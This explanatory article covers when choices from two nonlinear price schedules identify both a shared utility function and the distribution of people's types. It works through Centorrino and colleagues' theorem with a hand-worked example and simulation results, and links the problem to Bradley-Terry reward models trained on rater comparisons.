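# Can varied choice menus identify both a utility function and the distribution of human types?

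## Utility functions, types and what it means to identify them

Economists infer what people want from what they choose. A group's choices reflect both the values its members share and the ways they differ, and a branch of econometrics (the statistics of economic models) studies when an observer can separate the two. AI developers face the same problem when they train systems on human judgments. Suppose a developer shows two responses, A and B, to a large group of raters, and 70% prefer A. How much better is A by the standards the raters share, and how do the raters differ?

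Very different groups could produce the 70% figure. Every rater might lean mildly towards A and pick it seven times out of ten, depending on mood and attention. Or 70% of the raters might always pick A and the other 30% always pick B. In the second group, unlike the first, 30% of the raters get the response they like less whenever the system produces A.

### Menus, budget sets and types

A menu is the set of options open to a person, so the pair of responses is a menu with two entries. A shopper's menu is a budget set, which contains every combination of goods the shopper can afford. If bread costs two dollars and apples cost one, buying a loaf always means giving up two apples, and the budget set is linear. It is nonlinear when the price of one more unit depends on how much the person buys. For example, a postal operator might charge 50 cents for each of the first 100 letters and 30 cents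 for each letter after that. The price schedule P(q), the total price of q letters, is then 50 dollars at 100 letters and 65 dollars at 150.

Income tax bends the budget set in the same way. Blomquist, Hausman and Newey (2023), in *The Econometrics of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, write after-tax income as A(y) = y − T(y), where y is income before tax and T(y) is the tax on it. When the tax rate rises with income, each extra dollar earned adds less to A(y). They also give electricity tariffs and phone plans with some free calls as examples.

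A utility function gives higher numbers to options a person prefers. A person's type is whatever an observer cannot see that makes their preferences differ from other people's, and it can be one number or a long list. A random utility model combines the two. Everyone picks the best option on the menu by their own utility function, and choices vary because utility functions vary. Blomquist and colleagues use "random" to mean variation across people. Under a single tax schedule, incomes differ because preferences differ, and perhaps also because of errors in measurement or judgment. Other random utility models let one person's utility vary from occasion to occasion, so 70% could describe each rater as well as the group.

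A simple version for a single good comes from Centorrino, Fève and Florens (2026), in *Identification and Estimation of Consumers' Preferences from Repeated Observations under Nonlinear Pricing*. A person of type ε who consumes q units gets utility u(q) + qε. The function u is the same for everyone, and a higher ε makes every unit worth more. With utility in money terms, the person buys up to the point where one more unit is worth exactly what it costs:

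u′(q) + ε = P′(q)

Here u′(q) is the shared value of a little more of the good, and P′(q) is the price of a little more. The observer knows the price schedule and sees the quantities, but doesn't know the shared function u or the distribution of ε.

### Unlimited data and finite samples

It makes sense to ask whether any amount of data would determine u before asking how well an observer can estimate it. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel 2018), a survey of the many uses of the term "identification", starts from what an observer could learn from unlimited data of the kind at hand. A parameter is identified if that information, together with the model's assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. Two sets of parameter values that predict the same data are observationally equivalent, and an observer cannot distinguish them with any sample of that kind, however large.

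A small example shows how identification can fail with one menu. Suppose a good costs 10 per unit and purchases are spread evenly between 0 and 4 units. One analyst assumes that u′(q) = 10 − q. A person who buys q units must then have type ε = q, so types are spread evenly from 0 to 4. A second analyst assumes that u′(q) = 10 − 2q. The same person must then have type ε = 2q, so types are spread evenly from 0 to 8. Both accounts fit every purchase, however many customers there are. But if the price fell to 9, everyone would buy one more unit under the first account and only half a unit more under the second.

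So the disagreement is substantive, and a second menu gives a way to settle it. Centorrino and colleagues prove that two price schedules can be enough to identify both u and the distribution of types, under conditions on the schedules and the population. The underlying idea is old. According to Lewbel's history of the subject, the economist Philip Wright noticed in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifts in demand.

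Identification can also be partial, when even unlimited data narrow a parameter only to a set of more than one value. Lewbel gives the example of an observer who wants to know the average share of consumers' budgets spent on clothing but sees only the share spent on food. If food takes 30% on average, clothing must take between 0 and 70%, and the data can't narrow it further.

Estimation is separate from identification and comes after it. If 70% of 100 raters choose A, the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 61% to 79%. With 10,000 raters, it narrows to roughly 69% to 71%. Collecting more data of the same kind makes the percentage more precise, but it doesn't show whether the raters all lean mildly towards A or fall into two camps.

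Identification never comes from data alone. As Lewbel points out, even a randomised experiment needs a model, if only of how the data were generated. So when someone reports that choices identify people's values, it is useful to ask under which assumptions.

### Three kinds of data

The least informative data are a single cross-section, in which each person chooses once and everyone faces the same menu. The 70% figure and the purchases at a price of 10 are both of this kind.

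In repeated cross-sections, the observer draws a new sample from the same population after the tariff or the tax law has changed, so different people choose from the second menu. Centorrino and colleagues work with data like these. They have to assume that u and the distribution of types are the same in both samples, because if tastes changed between the two dates, the observer would mistake that change for a response to price.

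In the third kind of data, the observer records several choices by each person and knows who made each one. This helps even when the menu stays the same. If every rater chooses between A and B twice and the two answers are independent draws, raters who each pick A with probability 0.7 will repeat their answer 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while raters split into a group that always picks A and a group that always picks B will repeat theirs every time. Real people would remember their first answer, which would spoil this test, but asking the same person different questions can provide similar information. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* (2026) models judgments linked to individual judges. It splits the scores into a consensus direction, each judge's sensitivity to that consensus, and the remaining disagreement, and all three parts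 are identified under stated conditions.

### Order, intensity and comparison between people

Order is the easiest feature of utility to identify from choices. A rater who picks A over B, with no noise in the choice, has ranked A higher. But any increasing transformation of the rater's utility function (such as squaring a function with only positive values) would lead to the same choices. Lewbel describes the same limit for shoppers. An economist can work out from their demand which bundles they find equally good, but not how much utility a bundle gives them.

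Measuring how strongly someone prefers one option to another requires a unit, usually money. If a rater will give up five dollars to get A instead of B, having A rather than B is worth at least five dollars to that rater. The postal model uses money in this way, since each customer weighs the value of buying another unit against its price.

Comparison between people is harder still. Even if a second rater would give up ten dollars for A, A may not do this rater twice as much good, because ten dollars may mean less to someone with more money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* classifies the possible positions by which changes to people's welfare numbers leave the information in them unchanged. If each person's numbers can be stretched and shifted separately, statements about who gains more are meaningless. If everyone's numbers must be stretched by the same factor,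 such statements make sense, and so does the utilitarian rule of ranking options by the sum of welfare. Which position is right depends on what welfare is. According to the same entry, the comparison is harder to justify for felt pleasure, which only the person can experience, than for the satisfaction of desires or for objective goods. An analyst who averages many raters' scores therefore takes a position on how welfare compares between people, usually without saying so.

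### Location and scale

Even in a fully specified model, utility has no natural zero or unit. Adding a constant to the utility of every option, or multiplying all the utilities by the same positive number, does not change which option is best. Analysts therefore normalise utility by fixing its zero (the location) and its unit (the scale) by convention. They commonly set the utility of buying nothing to zero and the spread of the random part of utility to one.

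Conventions like these cause problems only when someone reads meaning into the numbers. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives the example of a temperature rise from 1°C to 11°C, which is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. A percentage change in utility is just as arbitrary. Choice probabilities are the same under every normalisation, and so are ratios between the weights people put on two attributes. Gao also distinguishes normalisations from assumptions that look like them. Assuming that the noise in people's choices follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, or the similar logistic one, is a substantive claim about behaviour, and only the zero and the unit within the chosen family can be set freely.

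Sometimes the unit of utility can't be chosen arbitrarily either. Lewbel notes that a study of willingness to pay has to measure utility in dollars, because any other scale gives wrong answers about how much people would pay.

How much of the liking for a good counts as "shared" depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero. In the model of Centorrino and colleagues, one can add a constant to u′, the shared value of another unit, and subtract it from every person's type without changing any purchase. They remove the ambiguity by setting the lowest type to zero. The differences between types and the way marginal value falls as quantity rises don't depend on this choice.

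### How raters' choices train a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a standard method for fitting language models to human preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on good answers written by people. They then collect comparisons, in which a rater picks one of two responses to the same prompt, and use them to train a reward model that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned version. The survey includes a comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma and another answered Cyril Ramaphosa, with a caution that the office can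 change hands. The rater preferred the second answer.

The link between scores and choices is normally the Bradley-Terry model. For a prompt x and responses A and B with scores r(x, A) and r(x, B), it sets

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, A) − r(x, B)]))

Equal scores give 50%. A share of 70% corresponds to a gap between scores of about 0.85, the natural logarithm of 70/30. Training finds the scores that make the raters' recorded choices most probable.

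The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so only differences in score are identified, as Liu and colleagues stress. Because raters compare responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt would not change the predicted choices. In general, one linear constraint is enough to identify the scores if a chain of comparisons connects all the items, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review of the statistical theory. The scale of the scores comes from the noise in the choices. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, write Bradley-Terry as a random utility model in which each response's utility is its score plus a random term of fixed spread. A gap of 0.85 is therefore measured relative to that spread. Careful and distracted raters could prefer A to B equally strongly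 and still produce different gaps.

The formula has one r and no variable for a rater's type, so it assumes that all votes come from the same noisy judge. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey of preference learning, lists differences between raters as one way real data violate this assumption. Such differences are common. Fang and colleagues report split votes on a substantial fraction of comparisons in several recent datasets. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the vote shares can represent a split only as a smaller gap between the two responses' scores. If half the raters strongly prefer A and the other half strongly prefer B, the two responses get the same score, just as they would if no rater could tell them apart.

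Fitting one score to a group that disagrees also amounts to choosing a voting rule. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that Bradley-Terry training on comparisons from people with hidden differences ranks options by Borda count, which gives an option one point from each voter for every option that voter ranks below it. Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three responses A, B, C, the other 40 rank them B, C, A, and every pair is compared equally often. Response A then earns 120 points, B earns 140 and C earns 40, so the reward model ranks B first, although 60 of the 100 raters prefer A to B.

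It is debatable whether that result is bad, since B is nobody's last choice. The problem is that the developer did not choose the rule and may not know it is in force. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), which treats this kind of training as implicit voting, also warns of the opposite error, in which averaging erases rare but important preferences. To protect the people who hold them, a developer would first have to find those people in the data. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that the distribution of rater types cannot be identified from comparisons of two responses at a time.

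## How two price schedules identify utility and types

In April 2026, Centorrino and colleagues published a theorem about two samples of customers who face different price schedules. Under a list of conditions, the two distributions of purchases are compatible with only one distribution of types and, up to a constant, only one shared utility function. This result is possible because a customer chooses a quantity, such as how many letters to post, which gives more detail than a rater's choice between two responses.

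### One schedule fits any distribution of types

Once the model allows for the value of money, a person of type ε maximises

u(Q) + Qε − τP(Q)

The new symbol τ stands for the utility of one unit of money, and it is the same for everyone who faces a given schedule. (If utility is in money terms, τ is 1.) The condition for the best quantity (the first-order condition) becomes

u′(Q) + ε = τP′(Q)

Now write φ(q) = u′(q) − τP′(q). This is the net gain from a little more of the good for the lowest type, whose ε is set to zero by convention. Someone who buys q must have type −φ(q). As long as φ falls when q rises, higher types buy more, so an observer who lines customers up by purchase has also lined them up by type. Let G(q) be the share of customers who buy q or less, and F(e) the share whose type is e or lower. A customer buys at most q exactly when their type is at most −φ(q), and therefore

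G(q) = F(−φ(q))

This one equation can't settle both F and the u inside φ.

In fact the failure is total. Choose any distribution of types you like, provided it has no gaps and no lumps, and let Λ be its quantile function, so that Λ(0.5) is the median type and Λ(0.9) the type that 90% of people fall below. Then set

u′(q) = τP′(q) − Λ(G(q))

With this u, a customer at any rank in the distribution of types buys what the customer at that rank in the sample bought. This choice is a maximum because φ(q) is now −Λ(G(q)), which falls as q rises. So an analyst with one schedule can assume that types are evenly spread, bunched near the bottom or bunched near the top, and in each case find a utility function that fits every purchase. The two accounts of the good that cost 10 per unit, with u′(q) = 10 − q and u′(q) = 10 − 2q, are two simple examples of the infinitely many that fit.

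### Comparing customers who buy the same quantity

Suppose the observer draws a second sample from the same population under a second price schedule, and one customer in each sample buys the same quantity q. The shared part of their marginal value, u′(q), is the same, so their types must differ by the difference in the marginal prices they face at q. For example, if another letter after the fiftieth costs 40 cents under the first schedule and 30 cents under the second, a customer who stops at 50 letters under the first values each letter 10 cents more than one who stops there under the second.

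In symbols, the two first-order conditions are

Λ(G₁(q)) = τ₁P₁′(q) − u′(q)

Λ(G₂(q)) = τ₂P₂′(q) − u′(q)

and subtracting one from the other removes u′:

Λ(G₁(q)) − Λ(G₂(q)) = τ₁P₁′(q) − τ₂P₂′(q)

The only unknown function left is Λ. It helps to rewrite the equation in terms of ranks. Suppose people buy more under schedule 1. Take the customer at rank α under schedule 2 (α = 0.5 is the median customer) and call their purchase q. Because schedule 1 customers buy more, a smaller share of them buy q or less. Call that share β(α), which equals G₁(G₂⁻¹(α)), and write r(α) for the difference in marginal prices at q, τ₁P₁′(q) − τ₂P₂′(q). Then

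Λ(β(α)) − Λ(α) = r(α)

The purchases and the price schedules directly determine both β and r. The schedules are numbered arbitrarily, and Centorrino and colleagues swap the numbers when convenient.

The observer still has to find the two values of money, τ₁ and τ₂. Multiplying τ₁, τ₂ and all the types by the same number leaves the equation unchanged, so the observer can set τ₂ = 1. To find τ₁, the observer looks for a quantity q at which G₁ and G₂ are equal. Customers who buy q have the same rank in both samples and therefore the same type, so their marginal prices must also be equal once converted into utility. This gives τ₁ = P₂′(q)/P₁′(q).

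### Why only one distribution fits

Suppose that two quantile functions both satisfied the equation, and let D(α) be the difference between them. Since r is the same for both, it cancels:

D(β(α)) = D(α)

The difference D between the two quantile functions is the same at rank α as at the lower rank β(α). Applying the equation again, it is also the same at β(β(α)), and so on. These ranks shrink towards zero because β(α) is below α at every rank strictly between 0 and 1. At rank zero the difference is zero, since both functions start from a lowest type of zero. If D is continuous, it must then also be zero at α, so the two quantile functions are the same.

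The proof also covers schedules under which low types buy more in one sample and high types buy more in the other. Then β(α) = α at some intermediate ranks. If there are finitely many such ranks, repeating the step from any other rank leads towards one of them, so D is constant on each of the intervals they separate. Because D is continuous, it has the same value on all of these intervals.

Repeating the step also gives a formula. The type at rank α exceeds the type at rank β(α) by −r(α), which in turn exceeds the type at rank β(β(α)) by −r(β(α)). Adding up all the differences gives

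Λ(α) = −[r(α) + r(β(α)) + r(β(β(α))) + …]

If the sum stops early, the missing part equals the type at the last rank reached, which is close to zero when that rank is close to zero. The paper gives two conditions under which the terms shrink geometrically. Near rank zero, each step must reduce the rank by at least a fixed proportion, and the price difference must vanish at least as fast as some power of the rank.

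Once Λ is known, u′(q) = τP′(q) − Λ(G(q)) gives the shared marginal value from either sample, and integrating it from zero gives u up to a constant. With only one schedule, an analyst could use this formula to justify any belief about types, but two schedules allow only one Λ.

### An example by hand

One of the paper's simulation designs is simple enough to solve with a calculator. The true utility function is u(Q) = 2Q − Q², and types lie between 0 and 1 with F(e) = e^1.5. The schedules are

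P₁(Q) = Q − Q²/2 + Q³/6, with τ₁ = 2

P₂(Q) = 2Q − Q²/2, with τ₂ = 1

The marginal prices, measured in utility, are 2 − 2q + q² under schedule 1 and 2 − q under schedule 2. A person of type ε has marginal utility 2 − 2q + ε. Setting this equal to each marginal price gives ε = q² under schedule 1 and ε = q under schedule 2, so the person buys √ε under schedule 1 and ε under schedule 2. The distributions of purchases are then G₁(q) = q³ and G₂(q) = q^1.5.

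Suppose now that we don't know the true utility function or types, and have only the schedules and the two distributions. Both distributions are zero at q = 0, where the marginal prices in money are 1 and 2, so their ratio gives τ₁ = 2. The distributions meet again at q = 1, where everyone has bought that much or less, and the marginal prices there are 0.5 and 1, which is again a ratio of 2. If the two ratios had differed, the model would have been wrong.

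A customer at rank α under schedule 2 buys α^(2/3). The share of schedule 1 customers who buy that much or less is the cube of that quantity, so β(α) = (α^(2/3))³ = α². At quantity q, the marginal price is q − q² higher under schedule 2 than under schedule 1. The steps down from the median customer are as follows.

| Rank under schedule 2 | Quantity bought | Rank of that quantity under schedule 1 | Difference in type |
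|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.630 | 25% | 0.233 |
| 25% | 0.397 | 6.25% | 0.239 |
| 6.25% | 0.157 | 0.39% | 0.133 |
| 0.39% | 0.025 | 0.0015% | 0.024 |
| 0.0015% | 0.0006 | almost 0 | 0.001 |

In the first row, someone at the median buys 0.630 under schedule 2. Under schedule 1, someone at the 25% mark buys the same quantity, and their type must be lower by 0.233. The second row starts from the 25% mark and moves down again. The differences add up to 0.630, which matches the true median type, 0.5^(2/3). For a general rank, all the terms cancel except α^(2/3), the quantile function of the true distribution. The shared marginal value is then 2 − q − q = 2 − 2q, which is correct.

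An analyst with only schedule 2 could wrongly assume that types are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The matching marginal value, u′(q) = 2 − q − q^1.5, reproduces the schedule 2 purchases perfectly. Under schedule 1, however, it implies that even the lowest type would keep buying until 2 − q − q^1.5 fell to 2 − 2q + q², which happens at about 0.38 units. Nobody should then buy less than that, but 5.6% of the schedule 1 customers do (the unrounded cutoff, cubed).

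Average purchases alone would barely have exposed the mistake, because the false account predicts an average of 0.748 under schedule 1 and the true average is 0.750. The method needs the whole distribution of purchases, and here the low end matters most.

### What goes wrong without each assumption

The strongest assumption is that people differ only in the single number ε, which raises the value of every unit equally. People may like the good more or less, but their marginal value falls equally fast as they buy more. The subtraction that removes u′ depends on this. If some people tired of the good faster than others, two customers who bought the same quantity would no longer share u′(q), and their types would not differ by the price difference alone. Differences in how much people care about money cause the same trouble, since τ has to be the same for everyone in a sample. The basic model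 also leaves no room for mistakes: a customer who buys too much through carelessness counts as a keener type. (People who differ in several ways at once are the subject of a later section, on insurance.)

Two schedules may not be enough to show that this assumption is wrong. Suppose type multiplies the shared value, so that a person of type ε values a little more of the good at ε × u′(q). Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the same chain of comparisons works. In the example above, with the lowest type now set to 1, this method produces a utility function and a distribution of types that match both samples almost perfectly but differ from the true ones. At a quantity of 0.9, the lowest type's marginal value is about 0.56 in the multiplicative model and 0.2 in the true one. Under a third schedule with a flat price of 1 per unit, the smallest purchase would be about 0.55 in the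 multiplicative model and 0.50 in the true one. Centorrino and colleagues mention tests of the model as one reason to extend the theory to more than two schedules, and in this example only a third schedule would expose the error.

The two samples must also share the same u and the same distribution of types. In the earlier example, where the price fell from 10 to 9, suppose the true marginal value is 10 − q. The price cut alone makes everyone buy one more unit. If everyone's type also rose by 1 between the two dates, perhaps because of a fashion, they would buy two more. An analyst who attributed the whole increase to price would conclude that marginal value falls half as fast as it really does, and that people differ half as much. The purchase data would not reveal the mistake. The observer also sees only people who buy something, so the theorem recovers the distribution of types among buyers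 but not among non-buyers.

The price schedules must be smooth, and the observer must know them or be able to estimate them. At a kink, the marginal price jumps. If it jumps up, as it does at the threshold of a higher tax bracket (covered in a separate section), people with a range of types choose the same quantity, so the observer can't assign a single type to it. If it jumps down, as in a postal tariff with a lower rate after 100 letters, customers either stay well below 100 or go far enough above it to benefit from the lower rate. For piecewise linear tariffs, Centorrino and colleagues assume that a smooth schedule can be used in place of the real one.

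Each person must also have a single best quantity. Under a volume discount, the marginal price falls as the quantity rises, so the shared marginal value must fall faster. Otherwise the first-order condition can hold at two quantities for the same person, and one of them may be worse than any nearby quantity. The worked example breaks two of the paper's regularity conditions at a single point. At a quantity of zero, marginal value and the schedule 1 marginal price fall at the same rate, and the density of types is zero at the lowest type, although the paper requires a positive density throughout. The series still adds up to the right answer.

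The comparison requires some quantities to appear in both samples. If the price of the good in the earlier example had fallen from 10 to 5, the range of purchases would have shifted from 0 to 4 units to 5 to 9 units, and the samples would have had no quantity in common. If the two distributions of purchases coincide over a whole range, each comparison in that range is between people of the same rank, and so of the same type, and the observer learns nothing about how types differ. The paper allows the distributions to meet only at a finite number of points.

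Types must form an unbroken range. A gap in types leaves a gap in purchases, and the chain of comparisons can then reach a quantity that nobody chose under the other schedule. The uniqueness proof also requires Λ to be continuous, and a gap makes Λ jump. The theorem therefore excludes some populations of real interest, such as a group split into two camps with nobody in between.

The least obvious condition is that, once money is converted into utility, both marginal prices equal u′(0) at a quantity of zero. The lowest type is then on the verge of buying under either schedule, so the chain of comparisons ends at a type the observer knows. A simple price cut does not satisfy this condition. When the price falls from 10 to 9 and marginal value is 10 − q, purchases range from 0 to 4 units before the cut and from 1 to 5 after it. Each comparison lowers the type by 1 and the rank by a quarter.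 Starting from the median, two steps lead to the lowest type, so the median type is 2. But starting from the 40% mark, one step leads to the 15% mark, where customers bought 0.6 units at the old price. Nobody buys so little at the new price, so the chain stops and the observer learns only that the type at the 40% mark lies between 1 and 2.

A second price reveals a little less than the earlier example suggested. The cut from 10 to 9 separates the two straight-line accounts, but it does not exclude a marginal value with a small ripple that repeats every unit, such as u′(q) = 10 − q − 0.1 sin(2πq), combined with types that ripple to match. That account fits the purchases at both prices exactly but predicts different purchases at prices in between. A customer who bought 0.25 units at 10 would buy 0.75 at 9.50 under the straight line and 0.91 under the ripple.

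### Hedonic models: one market or several

Economists first met this problem in hedonic models, which treat a product or a job as a bundle of attributes with a price attached to each. The standard example is a worker who accepts a higher risk of injury for a higher wage. Everyone in the market faces the same nonlinear wage schedule, and workers differ in ways the observer can't see.

Heckman, Matzkin and Nesheim (2009), in *Nonparametric Identification and Estimation of Nonadditive Hedonic Models*, explain why one market is not enough in general. Suppose a worker's marginal dislike of risk depends on the level of risk, on observed traits such as education, and on an unobserved type. In equilibrium, this marginal dislike equals the extra pay for a little more risk. But a worker with given traits and a given type chooses only one level of risk, so even an observer who could see types directly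 would learn that worker's marginal dislike only at that level. Choices still give bounds on the worker's dislike of risk. If a worker takes a riskier job when a safer one was available, the difference in wages must at least compensate that worker for the extra risk.

This result is compatible with *Identification and Estimation of Hedonic Models* (Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim, 2004), which proves that data from a single market generically identify preferences in an additive version of the model, because the additive model uses observed traits. The paper attributes earlier pessimism about identification to arbitrary linear approximations. In its leading case, marginal dislike is a function of risk, minus a function of the traits, minus the worker's type, ε. Two workers with different education who choose the same risk face the same marginal wage and share the same function of risk, so the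 difference in their types must exactly offset the effect of education.

Education thus serves the same purpose as the second price schedule in the postal model. The comparison is less informative, however, because a price difference is in known units and the effect of education is not, so the functions in the additive model are identified only up to location and scale. The observer must also assume something about how types relate to traits. One of the estimation methods that Ekeland and colleagues propose requires types to be statistically independent of the traits, and another requires only that the average type not vary with them. The basic model of Centorrino and colleagues has no observed traits, so an observer with only one price schedule has nothing to compare.

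Heckman and colleagues consider additivity too strong for some settings because it gives all workers the same curvature of utility, an objection that also applies to the postal model. If preferences are the same everywhere but the mix of workers and firms varies across markets, wage schedules vary too, and the same kind of worker chooses different levels of risk in different markets. They show that, with enough variation, the observer can recover the marginal dislike of risk without assuming additivity, at every combination of risk, traits and type that occurs in some possible market equilibrium. Two markets would give only two choices for each kind of worker. Additivity allows Centorrino and colleagues to use only two schedules.

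The meaning of "type" changes with the assumption. In the theorem for several markets, the distribution of types is known in advance. An analyst can define a worker's type as their rank, because the utility function can absorb any stretching of the scale. How utility varies with rank then captures all the differences between people, leaving no separate distribution to discover. In the postal model, a type is a value per unit of the good, so it makes sense to ask whether types are evenly spread or bunched.

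Some questions about welfare can be answered without either function. *Demand and Welfare Analysis with Hedonic Budget Constraints* (Bhattacharya, Oparina and Xu, 2026) studies families who choose where to live partly by the quality of local schools. If a reform weakens the link between rents and school quality, some families gain and others lose, and the paper calculates how much money would restore each family to its earlier level of utility. With data from many markets and types described by a single number, it obtains these amounts from the quantiles of demand without first recovering marginal utility. It also drops Heckman and colleagues' assumption that utility is linear in money, which implies that a family's income has no effect on its choice of neighbourhood.

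Types don't have to be a single number either, but other assumptions must then replace that one. In *Single Market Nonparametric Identification of Multi-Attribute Hedonic Equilibrium Models*, Chernozhukov, Galichon and colleagues (2017) show that one market is enough for identification with multidimensional types if the shape of preferences is restricted. In *Identifying Multidimensional Adverse Selection Models*, Aryal (2014) finds that one market is not enough once utility is nonlinear in the product's characteristics.

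### Earlier uses of two regimes

The idea of comparing the same population under two sets of rules predates the postal theorem. *Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions* (Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong, 2009) applies it to auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. Each bidder's type is their private valuation of the object, and all bidders share a utility function that describes their attitude to risk. Bids alone do not identify the model, since a high bid may come from a high valuation or from fear of losing. The paper shows that the utility function is identified if the number of bidders varies for reasons unrelated to their valuations. A bidder at a given rank in the distribution of valuations then has the same valuation in a small auction as in a large one, so the difference between the two bids provides information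 about risk aversion. The postal model instead compares different types who make the same choice.

Contracts resemble price schedules even more closely. In an adverse selection model, a principal such as an employer or a regulated firm's supervisor designs a contract for agents whose types it can't observe. The model has three parts, which are the principal's objective, the agents' utility function and the distribution of their types. D'Haultfoeuille and Février (2007), in *Identification and Estimation of Incentive Problems*, proved that an observer must know at least one of the three in advance, unless something outside the model changes the principal's objective. Such changes can allow partial or even full identification.

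A common way round the problem is to assume that the principal chose the best possible contract and to work backwards from it. This is awkward if the aim is to find out whether the contract was good. In *The provision of wage incentives*, D'Haultfœuille and Février (2020) set out to answer that question for Insee, the French statistical institute, which paid its interviewers a small basic wage per household plus a bonus for each completed interview. The bonus rose from 20.2 euros in 2002 to 22.9 euros in 2003. Among households that had been families at the last census, the average response rate rose from 79.8% to 83.1%. The comparison uses only these households because the 2003 survey deliberately included more families, who are easier to reach, so the whole samples would not have been comparable.

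With this one change, the interviewers' cost of effort and the distribution of their types are only partially identified. As with the price cut from 10 to 9, no level of effort has the same marginal reward under both contracts, because the higher bonus adds the same 2.7 euros to the reward for every interview. D'Haultfœuille and Février note that full identification results for a closely related class of models rely on conditions at the edge of the data, and they do not assume such conditions. Their argument has the advantage that it still holds if the higher bonus attracted better interviewers, whereas the postal theorem requires the same mix of types in both samples.

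The bounds alone were not enough to estimate how much Insee lost by using a simple bonus. D'Haultfœuille and Février also had to choose specific formulas for the cost function and the distribution of types, using the bounds to judge which formulas were plausible. They estimate that the loss was no more than 16% of what the best possible contract would have achieved.

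## How well the two-schedule method works on simulated and postal data

The formula for Λ, the quantile function of types, requires exact knowledge of both distributions of purchases. A real observer has to estimate them from samples, so every step in the chain of comparisons carries some error. Centorrino and colleagues turn the formula into an estimator, try it on simulated customers and apply it to advertising mail.

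### When to stop adding terms

The observer first estimates G₁ and G₂ by smoothing the purchases in each sample into a curve, then uses the two curves to estimate β. Next, the observer adds up the price differences along the chain of comparisons, as in the worked example, stopping after N differences.

Stopping early biases the estimate downwards by the type at the last rank reached. In the worked example with β(α) = α², five comparisons starting from the median leave out less than a millionth. Starting from the 99% mark, where the true type is 0.99, five comparisons leave out 0.81 and ten leave out 0.001. But each extra comparison adds sampling error because it relies on an estimated β.

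Under the paper's conditions, the bias shrinks exponentially as N grows, while the sampling error is roughly proportional to N/√n, where n is the sample size, so a modest N is enough. If N grows like log(n), the total error shrinks at a rate of about log(n)/√n, apart from a factor that barely changes with n. This is nearly as fast as the 1/√n rate expected when an analyst assumes a formula for utility and estimates a few numbers in it. In the simulations, the procedure stops when the ranks reached from different starting points have almost converged, or after 5 log(n) steps, which is 31 steps for 500 customers. Centorrino and colleagues acknowledge that this is a rule of thumb.

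The paper states its bias bound for all ranks at once, which is too strong. The proof relies on each step lowering the rank by a fixed proportion, but the paper's condition guarantees this only near rank zero. If the largest purchase is the same in both samples, a chain that starts at the top rank stays there, and chains that start near the top move down slowly. At the 99.9% rank in the worked example, the estimate is still missing half of the type after ten comparisons. The bound does hold for all ranks up to any fixed cutoff below the top, such as 95%.

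### Slow drifts that the equation barely registers

The problem is ill-posed, meaning that a tiny error in the data can correspond to a large error in the answer. Suppose the two schedules are so alike that each comparison lowers the rank by only 5%. Getting from the top to the 1% mark then takes about 90 comparisons. Suppose also that an estimate of Λ is correct up to the 1% mark, but that its error then grows by about 0.011 with each comparison back up the chain, reaching 1 at the top. The equation contains only differences in Λ between consecutive ranks in the chain, so this error changes no price difference by more than about 0.011. An observer whose price differences are off by that much can therefore be wrong about Λ by 1 for the highest types.

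A chain takes infinitely many steps to reach rank zero, so the same error could be spread over so many steps that it is arbitrarily small at each one. The estimator stops after N steps, which limits how many of these small errors can add up. The paper's condition on price differences near rank zero also rules out drifts spread ever more thinly over the lowest ranks.

The paper's appendix also claims that the operation that turns Λ into the differences Λ(β(α)) − Λ(α) is compact, meaning that it turns any bounded sequence of functions into one with a convergent subsequence. The proof requires a common limit on how abruptly the functions can change, and derives it from the continuity of each function. But continuity doesn't guarantee a common limit, because the continuous functions between −1 and 1 include waves of every frequency.

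The worked example is a counterexample. If waves are zero outside the ranks from 30% to 50%, squaring moves those ranks to between 9% and 25%, where the waves are zero, so within the original range the operation just flips each wave upside down. A sequence of faster and faster waves doesn't converge when flipped, so the operation is not compact. *Spectrum of Weighted Composition Operators Part IV* (Kitover, 2016) gives another way to see this. For smooth substitutions like β, the spectrum (a generalisation of the set of eigenvalues) contains a whole circle or ring of values, and a compact operation can have only a countable number.

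The mistake matters little, since neither the uniqueness proof nor the estimator uses compactness, and the slow drifts make the problem ill-posed anyway. But it does change the kind of ill-posedness. Flemming and Hofmann (2025), in *New aspects of ill-posedness classification in Banach spaces*, classify ill-posed problems as type I if restricting the set of candidate functions can partly cure them, and type II if it can't. Ill-posed problems with compact operators are type II, but this one is type I. The equation preserves sharp local features of the distribution of human types at full strength and loses only the slow drifts.

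Compactness can matter for other estimators. *Regularization of linear ill-posed problems involving multiplication operators* (Mathé, Nair and Hofmann, 2019) reports that a lack of compactness matters little when the noise is bounded and deterministic, but that standard methods need changes when the noise is random.

### Simulated customers

Centorrino and colleagues simulate two designs with the same utility function and types. Design 1 uses the schedules from the worked example. In Design 2, low types buy less under schedule 1 than under schedule 2, and high types buy more. The table gives the largest error in each estimated function, averaged over many simulated samples. Types and utility both run from 0 to 1.

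| Customers per sample | Design 1, types | Design 1, utility | Design 2, types | Design 2, utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.121 | 0.029 | 0.142 | 0.042 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.021 | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| 2,500 | 0.061 | 0.013 | 0.135 | 0.029 |

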